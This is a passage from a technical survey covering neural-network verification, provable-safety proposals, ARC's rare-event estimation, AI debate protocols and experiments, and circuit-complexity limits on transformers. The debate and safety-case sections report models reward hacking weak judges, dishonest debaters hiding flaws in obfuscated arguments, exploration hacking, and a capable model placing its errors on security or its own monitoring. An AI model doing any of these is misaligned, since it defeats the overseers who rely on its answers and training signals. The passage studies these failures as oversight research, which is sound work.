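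These certificates are much weaker against an attacker who can change every pixel slightly. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 numbers, so a change of Euclidean length 0.5, spread evenly, alters each by only 0.5/√150,528, or about a third of one brightness level. In 2020 several groups, including one with Avrim Blum, a coauthor of the three-node theorem, proved that smoothing has this weakness with any noise distribution, Gaussian or not. For the certificate to hold for any underlying classifier against such attacks, the noise must grow like the square root of the number of pixels.

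This asymptotic result already matters at ordinary image sizes. To certify a change of 4 brightness levels in every pixel, the Gaussian method would need a Euclidean radius of about 6.1. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies received the same label, the noise's standard deviation σ would have to be at least 1.6, which is more than the range from black to white and enough to hide the image.

### From verified networks to frontier models

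VGG16, the largest network in the competition, has 138 million weights. Moonshot's 2025 language model Kimi K2 has about a trillion, over 7,000 times as many. Some verification work has reached small language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether GPT-2, with 124 million weights, keeps the same most likely next token when the numbers representing its input change slightly. It certified 20 of 50 samples for changes of up to 0.002. These certificates aren't strict proofs, because the method relies on error estimates multiplied by a safety factor of 2. That factor was chosen because 450 tests using it turned up no false certificates.

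Part of this gap is due to computational difficulty. "The next token stays the same when the input changes slightly" is a precise claim, but it is hard to prove because bounds loosen as they pass through many attention layers, and branching can't yet make up for the lost precision. Faster methods may help, as they did for ACAS Xu. We can't predict whether they will from NP-completeness alone, since it applied to the ACAS Xu networks too.

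Even an infinitely fast verifier could not prove that a general-purpose model is safe, because nobody has a formal specification of safe behavior for such a model. For ACAS Xu, engineers could write "never advise 'clear of conflict' when another aircraft is close and directly ahead" as a few inequalities. No one knows how to write "never deceive the user" or "never help someone make a biological weapon" as a condition on a model's output probabilities. A second network could classify outputs as harmful, but a proof would then cover that network's classifications, including its mistakes. For claims about alignment, the missing specification is probably a larger obstacle than verification speed.

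### The dispute over provable safety

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proofs are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. Under their proposal, an AI system would extract what a network has learned, rewrite it as ordinary code, and prove that the code meets its specification, so nobody would have to verify a huge network directly. Finding the proof might be very hard, but a short, trusted program could check it, so people wouldn't need to trust the AI that found it. NP-hardness doesn't rule out this plan, because a designer needs only one useful system that comes with a proof, not a method that can verify every possible network.

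*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposed a framework with three parts. A world model describes how an AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier certifies that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate can be a limit on the probability of harm instead of an absolute guarantee.

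Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and applies to the physical world only as far as the model behind it is accurate. Many of the harms people fear from AI involve systems such as the human body or a society, which nobody can model or measure precisely enough. Dickson also doubted that AI would remove these limits in time to help.

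AI has since become much better at finding proofs, as the Lean-checked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture shows. It can also build verifiers. Two researchers made Vibecheck in two months, mostly by directing Anthropic's coding agent, and it came second in VNN-COMP 2026 with 97% of the winner's score. These results support Tegmark and Omohundro's expectation that AI will do the mathematical work. But they don't answer Dickson's main objection, because a better prover still needs an accurate model and the right theorem to prove. Provable safety seems most promising for narrow systems with well-understood surroundings, such as aircraft controllers, and much less promising for an AI that talks to people about anything.

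### Matching sampling instead of proving safety

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical alignment research, wants to estimate the probability that a model does something catastrophic on inputs from a given distribution, rather than prove that it never does. Developers could then train the model to lower that probability, while another process searched for distributions that raise it. Running the model on random inputs is a poor way to estimate very small probabilities, because a catastrophe that happens once in 10^18 runs would almost never show up.

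ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how understanding a network's structure could reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the structure of the model and detector shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a report is the product of the three, 10^−18. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples instead of 10^18.

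ARC's matching sampling principle is a conjecture that methods based on structure can always do at least as well as sampling. Let M(c, x) be the output of a network on a random context c and a random input x. The goal is to estimate the average of M(c, x) over x for a given c. According to the principle, every network architecture has an estimator, and every setting of the weights has an explanation at most a constant factor longer than the weights themselves, such that for any tolerance ε:

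- The estimator takes at most a constant times 1/ε² as long as one run of the network.
- Its squared error, averaged over c, is at most ε² times the average variance of M(c, x) over x.
- It is "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces its answer from the network's structure instead of generalizing from samples.

The first two conditions describe what averaging 1/ε² random runs achieves. With ε = 0.01, that means 10,000 runs. Without the context c, an explanation could just state the final answer. The explanation needn't make sense to people. The third condition has no formal definition yet, so the principle isn't a fully mathematical statement.

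ARC aims only to match sampling across all networks, because some have little structure to exploit. If a network's output depends on 1,024 effectively random results and there is time to check only 512, even an ideal estimator can do only slightly better than sampling. Beating sampling on every rare event is also unrealistic, because distinguishing a tiny probability from zero is as hard as SAT in general. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on all networks will do far better on trained ones, which are highly structured. For practical use, someone must also be able to find the explanation. ARC conjectures that an algorithm can build it alongside training in about the same amount of time, roughly doubling the total compute.

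An accurate average still isn't a guarantee for every input, and a hidden backdoor with a rare trigger would barely change it.

So far the results cover much simpler systems than language models. In 2025 ARC found a mechanistic method that competes with sampling at estimating how much of a sphere satisfies several random linear inequalities. It adds one inequality at a time and approximates the result with a polynomial. ARC extended the method to estimate the probability that a random assignment satisfies a random SAT formula. Its method for wide networks with random weights passes statistics such as means, variances and higher-order correlations from layer to layer. ARC had experiments showing that this method was competitive with sampling, along with a sketch of a proof.

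Training makes the problem harder because this method leaves out high-order correlations, which training can make important. ARC had a partial solution for networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the output weights. ARC could list the necessary information in the explanation, but still needed an efficient way to add up the resulting terms when the hidden layer is large but not enormous.

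## Debate as a way to supervise stronger AI, 2018 to 2026

Nobody can write a formal specification of safe behavior for a general-purpose model, but people can often tell whether a particular answer is good. Developers train models on these judgments, but this works less well when the answers are too long or technical for the judges to check. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems argue about the answer while a weaker judge, usually a person, decides who wins.

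### The debate game and PSPACE

Both debaters see the question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements until the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so developers can train a model by having it debate copies of itself. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues said experiments would have to settle whether it is.

"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) supported the idea with a theorem about PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the input size, with no limit on time. PSPACE includes all of NP, and most theorists believe it is larger. A judge that is a polynomial-time algorithm can solve only problems in P by itself. With one debater, it can decide problems in NP, because the debater can supply a solution for it to check. With two debaters who take turns replying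 to each other, the theorem extends this to PSPACE. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the input size and both debaters play optimally, then for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge that reaches the right answer.

One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She must split the range in half and give counts for the two halves that add up to seven. Bob picks the half he disputes, and Alice splits that half the same way.

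| Disputed range | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the two halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 and 3 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 | |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. The full tree of possible debates ends in 16 numbers, but the judge had to check only four sums and one number. If Alice had said six and counted correctly throughout, Bob would have lost whichever halves he chose. Doubling the range adds only one split, so the judge could settle a count over a range of 2^300 numbers after 300 splits.

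But Bob has to know which half contains the error. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^150 steps, or roughly 10^45, for numbers up to 2^300. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues described the result as an analogy and didn't expect real networks to solve every problem in PSPACE.

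"AI safety via debate" also reported a small experiment with MNIST digits. The judge was a network that saw only a few pixels of each image. It identified 59.4% of digits from six random nonzero pixels and 48.2% from four. In the debates, one player argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels, and the judge chose between the two digits. The honest player won for 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four. When the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge chose any wrong digit, these figures fell to 74.4% and 59.7%.

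Some of the improvement came from giving the judge two digits to choose from instead of ten, although the liar could pick whichever of the nine wrong digits worked best. The players were search programs with full access to the judge, not trained networks, and they couldn't lie about a pixel. The experiment therefore shows that the honest player had an advantage when both sides played well in front of one particular judge, but not that training would produce such play.

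### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a serious problem in debates between people about physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. The debater argues for many plausible subclaims that would support the wrong answer, each with about an even chance of being false. Several of them are then false, but the opponent doesn't know which.

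Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. A fast test proves that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them on an ordinary computer. Suppose Alice claims that the number is prime because nothing from 2 to its square root divides it. As in the counting debate, she splits the range in half and claims that neither half contains a factor. Bob knows that one half does, but he doesn't know which. If he guesses at every split, his chance of ending at the factor is about 1 in 10^308.

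This doesn't contradict the PSPACE theorem, because a Bob with unlimited computing power would factor the number and choose the correct half every time. Real debaters have limited computing power, so they can easily tell the lie but can't feasibly refute it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters run in polynomial time, a judge can trust only answers to problems in MA. This class is like NP, except that the checker may use random numbers and occasionally make a mistake. It is probably far smaller than PSPACE.

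They doubted that the RSA example itself would fool a judge, because Bob could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. But they found nothing that would reveal the physics arguments as false. A judge can't simply reject long arguments, because an honest argument can also have many steps, all of which must be right for the conclusion to hold.

### Doubly-efficient debate

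*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced a debate in which the honest side needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of her argument. The other, Bob, points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find an error by going through the steps in order, so Alice can't hide one. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

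The theorem requires an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. This excludes answers that an AI reaches through concepts it can't explain step by step to a layperson. Even when a full explanation exists, a polynomial number of steps may be too many to write out. The theorem also assumes the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately.

Because people don't always give the same judgment, the theorem has a further condition. If the probability of each human judgment changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer may change by at most K · δ, for some number K. The number of judgments needed then grows as K², so it is constant if K is constant. But that constant is large. With K = 1 and the numbers in the published protocol, the judge needs about 20 million human judgments of the disputed step. (A Lean version of the proof uses different constants.)

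*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) showed that when judgments aren't noisy and a circuit of s logic gates computes the answer, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits. For a billion gates, that is 33 bits: 30 to identify the gate that Bob disputes, and three for Alice's claims about its output and two inputs. This bound is concrete, but it requires every gate to have a definite rule, and few questions put to human judges take that form.

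### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returned to arguments that are too long to write out. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only gives probabilities for them and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim to examine further and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She earns a reward if she is right, and the reward is larger when Bob's error is larger.

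In the RSA example, suppose Alice splits the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains it. Bob says that each range has a 10% chance of containing the factor. If Alice can't find the factor either, she will probably pick a range without it, where Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. After another split into ten, his estimate will probably be off by only one percentage point. Alice therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw she can't locate herself.

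An honest Alice can win if she knows the correct answer to every subclaim in her breakdown and the breakdown is stable. A breakdown is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ · ε chance of being wrong. For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most of the studies find this. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that conclusion, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion depends on 1,000 steps that must all be correct, ρ is 1,000. The protocol therefore suits conclusions based on many pieces of evidence better than mathematical proofs.

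If no stable breakdown exists, the judge may reject a true claim, but Bob can still defeat false ones. Rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one, but it means the protocol can't use some of what the debaters know.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three of its authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

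Even in the corrected theorem, the proven upper limit on Bob's calls to Alice's model is high. With q subclaims per split, d levels of splitting and an input of n bits, the limit is proportional to q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η². The margin of error η must be smaller than 1/ρ^(d+1), the reward an honest Alice can count on. If q = 10, ρ = 2, n = 1,000 and η is one-tenth of that reward, then, ignoring the unstated constant, the limit falls below the number of claims at the bottom of the tree only when there are at least 48 levels, and so at least 10^48 such claims. Bob may need far fewer calls than the limit, and *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of research problems from the UK AI Security Institute, asks whether anyone can improve the bound.

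The theorem also doesn't show that training would find a suitable Bob. Its proof that one exists uses a procedure that takes exponential time, which the UK AI Security Institute thinks is probably unavoidable. The theorem is about expressivity, so researchers would need separate evidence of learnability.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, question whether real debaters would be equally capable and whether one of them would be truthful. They prove that a weak judge can sometimes check a single AI's work without an opponent. Their main condition is that the conclusion would not change if a small share ε of the human judgments were wrong. In one version, which assumes a cheating AI is limited to polynomial time, the judge needs only about 1/ε human judgments.

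Like stability, this condition excludes arguments that a few mistakes could ruin. Barnes and Christiano already suspected in 2020 that a judge could trust only arguments that are short or robust enough, and they thought many important decisions couldn't be justified with such arguments. Later theorists have made the condition precise but haven't removed it.

### Experiments with people and language models

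Most debate experiments use a simpler format, with a few rounds of free text and no systematic splitting of claims. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested debates of one or two turns between people about long stories and found no significant improvement in the judges' accuracy. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues let people debate at greater length and quote from a story that the judge couldn't see. Judges did better with these debates than with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues also hid the story from the judge and got good results with language models as debaters.

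Some of this benefit probably came from the quotations, which gave judges information they lacked. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate in 2024 on tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters could, and it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments from 507 people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, each in three turns of at most 100 words. About half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Debate made people more accurate, but consultancy didn't. Some of the language models that served as judges improved, and others got worse.

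| Experiment | Judges | Comparison | Accuracy in comparison | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | people | consultancy | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | people | no debate | 60% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | language models | no debate | 48% | 76% |
| Carro and colleagues | people | before debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | before debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
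| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | before debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment chose between two statements, so guessing would have given 50%. Debate corrected many mistaken beliefs, but the people who read it still did only a little better than chance. (The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 wasn't statistically significant.)

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when debate helps, using five pairs of models. One model solved programming or logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with its solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. With three pairs, the judge scored 14 to 16 points out of 100 higher with debate than with consultancy, mainly because it accepted fewer wrong solutions. With the other two, there was no significant difference. Debate helped only when the critic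 was better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Five pairs are too few to establish this as a general rule.

Debate may not be the best format for the weakest judges, who need the most help. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a format in which two models work through their disagreement together. For one pair of models, the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with the collaborative format than with debate, while stronger judges did about 3% worse.

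Debate was meant as a training method, and models can learn the judge's weaknesses during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the known correct answers.

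The critic needed a word limit, though. In early runs without one, it learned to write long critiques and won almost every debate because the judge was biased toward longer text. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably go wrong in this way unless developers restrict the players. False criticism succeeded in those runs, contrary to the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The limit of up to 150 words fixed the problem but also kept the critic from explaining complicated objections.

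None of these experiments tests the PSPACE theorem or the theorems that followed it. The theorems describe how the debaters' and judge's work grows with problem size, while the experiments used a few rounds on problems of roughly fixed difficulty. In the PSPACE theorem, extra rounds let the judge decide harder problems, but in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and the benefit came from a single independent critique. A direct test would use longer and longer arguments and measure whether the judge remained accurate while the honest debater's work grew slowly. Barnes and Christiano's debates came closest because they split claims recursively, and they showed that one of the theorem's assumptions fails in practice.

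### Asymptotic guarantees in a safety case

The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team wants to use asymptotic guarantees as one part of a safety case, and doesn't treat a theorem about debate as proof that a model is safe. An asymptotic guarantee here is a proof that a training process will produce a specified property, such as honesty, if it has enough good human data, training time and network capacity. Developers would also need evidence that a real training run had come close enough to that ideal. The team thinks experiments on current models may not provide enough evidence to justify trusting much more capable ones, while full formal verification may be too hard.

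In 2025 Marie Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case based on debate for an AI that does research inside an AI company. The developer would have to show that the model had become good at debate, that being good at debate makes a model mostly honest, that the model would stay honest after deployment, and that its work could tolerate some errors. Complexity theory mainly supports the second of these claims, and according to the UK AI Security Institute, every debate protocol so far is inadequate in some way even for that.

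It is hard to show that a model has become good at debate if the model doesn't cooperate. In "exploration hacking", a model deliberately avoids giving its best answers during training, so training never rewards them. A theorem about the best possible play is then little help in predicting how the trained model behaves. Systematic human error is another problem, because averaging more judgments removes random mistakes but not mistakes that most people make. A debater could learn to steer the argument toward questions that people tend to get wrong.

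Even a successful guarantee would usually allow a small error rate ε. Learning theory normally treats these errors as random, but the institute's team warns that a sufficiently capable model might choose where to make them. If a model makes a million decisions and 99.9% are correct, a thousand errors scattered at random might do little harm. But the same guarantee would also allow all thousand errors to fall on the decisions that matter most, such as those about security or the model's own monitoring. The prover-estimator theorem has this weakness because it limits Alice's average error rate over a distribution of questions, not which questions she gets wrong.

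## What transformers can and cannot compute, 2020 to 2026

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it takes the same number of sequential steps to produce each token whether its input has ten tokens or a million. Since 2020, theorists have tried to work out which problems it can't solve as a result. Most of their theorems are about what a transformer can compute in a single pass, between reading the input and producing one token.

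### Circuits of fixed depth

A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates without loops. Each gate computes a simple function of input bits or other gates' outputs, and one gate gives the answer. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the answer, which is the number of steps it needs if all gates at the same level work at once. Since each circuit takes inputs of only one length, theorists study families with one circuit for each length n. In the three classes below, the number of gates grows at most polynomially with n.

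| Class | Depth | Gates | Example of a problem in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | constant | AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs | adding two binary numbers |
| TC0 | constant | the same, plus majority gates | parity, multiplication, sorting |
| NC1 | proportional to log n | AND, OR and NOT, with at most two inputs | composing permutations of five objects |

A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Adding constant inputs lets it test whether at least j of the other inputs are 1, which makes parity easy to compute. For example, the number of 1s among four bits is odd if it is at least one but not at least two, or at least three but not at least four. The circuit needs one level of these counting gates, gates that combine their outputs in pairs, and an OR, so its depth stays the same for any number of bits. Theorists proved in the early 1980s, without any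 unproved assumption, that AC0 circuits can compute neither parity nor majority.

AC0 is strictly contained in TC0, which is contained in NC1. Most theorists believe that TC0 is strictly contained in NC1, but nobody has proved it.

### From parity to TC0

In 2020 Michael Hahn proved two limits on how transformers handle parity. One applies to "hard" attention, a simplification in which each attention head reads only the highest-scoring token. Fixing a small share of the input bits can make such a transformer ignore nearly all the others, so it can't compute parity on long inputs.

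The other limit applies to softmax attention, which real transformers use. If the weights stay the same as the input length n grows, no token can receive more than about a 1/n share of a head's attention, so changing one bit changes the output by an amount proportional to 1/n. Changing one bit always flips the parity, so the outputs for odd and even inputs must get closer together as n grows, and the model's confidence falls toward 50%.

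Hahn's theorem correctly limits how confident a softmax transformer can be about parity, but it doesn't imply that transformers can't express parity. In 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed a softmax transformer that gets parity right at every length. Its first layer computes the share of 1s by attending equally to all tokens. It then finds the position whose number equals the count of 1s, and its second layer determines whether that position is odd or even. For an input of n bits, the margin between the two answers shrinks roughly as 1/n², so at 1,000 bits it is around a millionth. Chiang and Cholak also showed that layer normalization, a standard component that rescales each token's numbers, can enlarge the margin enough to make the model confident.

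Other theorists looked for the smallest circuit class that contains everything a transformer can do. The usual method, explained in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), is to replace each operation in a layer with a small circuit and then join the circuits for all the layers. The total depth is fixed because the number of layers is fixed. Hard attention needs only AND, OR and NOT gates, which puts transformers that use it in AC0. Softmax attention has to average n numbers, which takes majority gates. William Merrill, Ashish Sabharwal and Noah Smith placed transformers with a form of averaging attention in TC0 in 2022, and Merrill and Sabharwal extended the result to softmax attention in 2023.

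The TC0 result assumes that the precision of the model's numbers grows like log n, where n is the input length. For a million tokens, that is about 20 bits. With a fixed number of bits, a transformer can't represent a fraction as small as 1/n once n is large enough, and it can compute only functions in AC0. Real computers use a fixed number of bits, but that number can be large enough for any input the model will receive.

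### Tracking five cups

Suppose someone repeatedly rearranges five cups in a row. State tracking here means using the list of moves to work out where each cup ends up. Move a shifts every cup one place to the right, with the last cup going to the front. Move b sends the cups at positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to positions 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4, respectively.

| Cup | Start | After a | After b | After undoing a | After undoing b |
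|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

If we leave out a and the step that undoes it, b and its undoing cancel, and every cup returns to its starting place. The same happens if we leave out b and its undoing. The cups end up out of place only if the list contains both a and b, so the four steps work as an AND gate. Together, the four steps again cycle all five cups, so with the positions renumbered they can be an input to another such gate. With four cups or fewer, this method fails because nesting it three deep always leaves the cups where they started.

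David Barrington used this idea in the 1980s to turn any NC1 circuit into a list of moves of five objects. Each level of AND gates multiplies the number of moves by at most four, so a circuit of depth log₂ n becomes a list of at most n² moves. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives the general result that the five-object problem is NC1-complete, or as hard as anything in NC1. A transformer with a fixed number of layers could therefore track five objects through lists of every length only if TC0 and NC1 were the same.

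The theorem concerns lists of every length, so it gives no reason why a large model should fail on a list of 50 moves. Moves can be combined in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on, so a million moves take only 20 rounds. Bingbin Liu and colleagues showed in 2023 that transformers can use such shortcuts, with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the number of moves. If each round took two layers, a 60-layer model could in principle track five cups through a billion moves in one pass.

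### Whether TC0 and NC1 differ

Whether this separation holds was still an open question in November 2026, although AI settled several famous questions in complexity theory that year. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (January 2026) calls the separation widely believed but unproven, and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026) still assumes it.

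Whether TC$^0$ equals NC$^1$ looks hard to settle, because theorists can't rule out much more surprising possibilities about weaker circuits. *Topology inside NC$^1$* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether polynomial-size, constant-depth circuits with AND, OR and NOT gates and gates that count modulo 6, chosen freely for each input length, could solve every problem solvable in exponential time. In late November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson describes as a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Their proofs are about circuits that add and multiply numbers, and they don't separate TC$^0$ from NC$^1$.

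Some limits on transformers don't depend on the conjecture. In 2024 Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved that a transformer with L layers that reads from left to right can't apply L functions in sequence unless its width grows as a power of the input length. A transformer with one more layer can do it with a much smaller width.

### What chain of thought adds

A model that writes intermediate tokens can track the cups by writing the new arrangement after each move. Each step then requires only the latest arrangement and the next move, so a fixed number of layers is enough. Kolaitis and Sengupta summarize how the power of transformers grows with the length of the chain of thought, assuming about log n bits of precision.

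| Tokens written for an input of length n | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|
| none, or about log n | only problems in TC0 |
| about n | NC1-complete problems such as the five cups, but nothing that needs more than quadratic time |
| any polynomial in n | exactly the problems in P |
| no limit | anything a computer can compute |

(The quadratic limit and the result about P are for averaging hard attention, in which a head averages the tokens that tie for the highest score.)

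For an input of 100,000 tokens, log₂ n is about 17, so a sentence of reasoning adds nothing in the asymptotic theory.

To prove the stronger results, theorists show how a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, an idealized computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The tokens the transformer generates replace the tape by recording each of the machine's steps. The transformer adds up the machine's past movements to get its current position, finds the last step at which the machine was there, and reads the symbol the machine wrote then.

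The results above concern expressivity, but Huang and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer trained by gradient descent learns to track state through a chain of thought on the five-object problem. Earlier learnability proofs, including Kim and Suzuki's for parity, covered only problems in TC0.

The type of move affects how far the learned skill extends. If exactly one move leads from each state to each other state, as on a clock face, a model trained on short problems can solve far longer ones. With permutations of five objects, many different moves take a given object from one place to another. These moves act as distractors for the attention layer, so the model can solve problems only a constant factor longer than those in its training. Huang and colleagues proved that the model can solve longer problems by training on its own answers and doubling the length at each stage, so going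 from 8 moves to 1,024 takes seven stages. Their experiments with small transformers agreed with both predictions.

### Seven theories and 19 tasks

By 2026 theorists had several competing accounts of what transformers can do in one pass. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared seven of them in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*. They determined whether each of 19 tasks is easy or hard under each theory, writing new proofs where the literature had no answer, and then tested the predictions in three kinds of experiment.

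The tasks included computing simple functions of a bit string, such as majority and parity, and functions of a few hidden positions. They also included looking up positions named in the input, adding binary numbers, matching brackets, and answering questions about graphs. In the "k-hop" tasks, the model finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current symbol, moves to the symbol after it, and does this k times.

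- **Same length.** They trained small four-layer transformers on inputs of one size, from 8 to 256, and tested them on new inputs of that size. They used between 256 and 65,536 training examples and five random starts for each setup.
- **Longer inputs.** They trained transformers on sizes 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. They tried 27 combinations of model size and positional encoding, the method of telling the model where each token is, again with five random starts.
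- **Pretrained language models.** They gave GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a description of each task and three solved examples, with reasoning turned off and sizes up to 128.

A model counted as solving a task at a given size if its accuracy reached 90% on a scale where 0% is the score of the best constant answer. For parity, where guessing gives 50%, that means 95% correct. Scores for brackets and addition, which require a whole sequence of correct answers, were not rescaled. A task counted as easy if at least one model solved it at the largest size. In the test on longer inputs, the same model also had to solve it at every smaller size.

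| Theory | A task is easy if | Same length (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16) | Language models (17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | a program can solve it by counting earlier tokens and comparing the counts | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Star-free | it depends on the order of symbols, with no counting | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | AC0 circuits can solve it | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| BAPO | only a fixed amount of information has to pass from the start of the input to the rest | 12 | 8 | 8 |
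| TC0 | TC0 circuits can solve it | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| MPC | many small computers can solve it in a fixed number of rounds of messages | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | changing one random bit rarely changes the answer | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Always "hard" | never | 11 | 10 | 15 |

Each score is the number of predictions that matched the outcome. The last row, added here for comparison, shows the score of a constant guess, calculated from Altabaa and colleagues' grades. C-RASP did clearly better than the constant guess on small transformers but worse on pretrained language models, while TC0 did worse in all three experiments. A theory that predicts worse than a constant guess is of little use for forecasting, but the test isn't quite fair to TC0, because the theorem proves only that transformers can't compute anything outside TC0, not that they can compute everything in it.

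The grades also depend on the training budget and luck. In the test on longer inputs, matching one type of bracket with unlimited nesting counted as easy because one of 135 trained models succeeded.

### Programs that count

C-RASP is a small programming language that Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024. At each position, a program can count how many tokens up to that point satisfy some condition and compare these counts. Each count corresponds to an attention head that attends equally to all those tokens. A transformer can therefore implement any C-RASP program, so the language gives a lower bound on what transformers can express, whereas TC0 is an upper bound.

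A C-RASP program can check whether brackets balance in a string of any length by counting the opening and closing brackets up to each position. The string is balanced if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the totals are equal at the end. The program rejects "())(", for example, because the first three characters include two closing brackets and only one opening one. C-RASP can't express parity, because comparing a fixed number of counts doesn't show whether a large count is odd or even. It also can't check strings with two types of bracket and unlimited nesting, because the program would have to keep track of the order of the open brackets.

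This focus on rules that work at every length may be why C-RASP did best on longer inputs. In 2025 Xinting Huang and colleagues studied an idealized learner that always picks the simplest transformer that fits all the short inputs. They proved that this learner will also succeed on longer inputs if variants of C-RASP can express the task. Real training doesn't search for the simplest transformer, so the proof gives a reason to expect success but doesn't guarantee it.

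C-RASP's main weakness is that its attention can't depend on content. Altabaa and colleagues proved that it can't express even the one-hop task, which real transformers learned and, in 5 of the 27 setups, extended to inputs of size 256. Language models of many sizes contain circuits that do this lookup. Altabaa and colleagues also constructed a family of retrieval tasks for which any C-RASP program must have size at least about 2^m/m, while one softmax attention head needs width only about m. For m = 20, ignoring constants, the program size is at least about 52,000 and the head width is about 20.

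### Why predictions of "hard" did better

Adding up the results for all seven theories shows a large difference between the two kinds of prediction.

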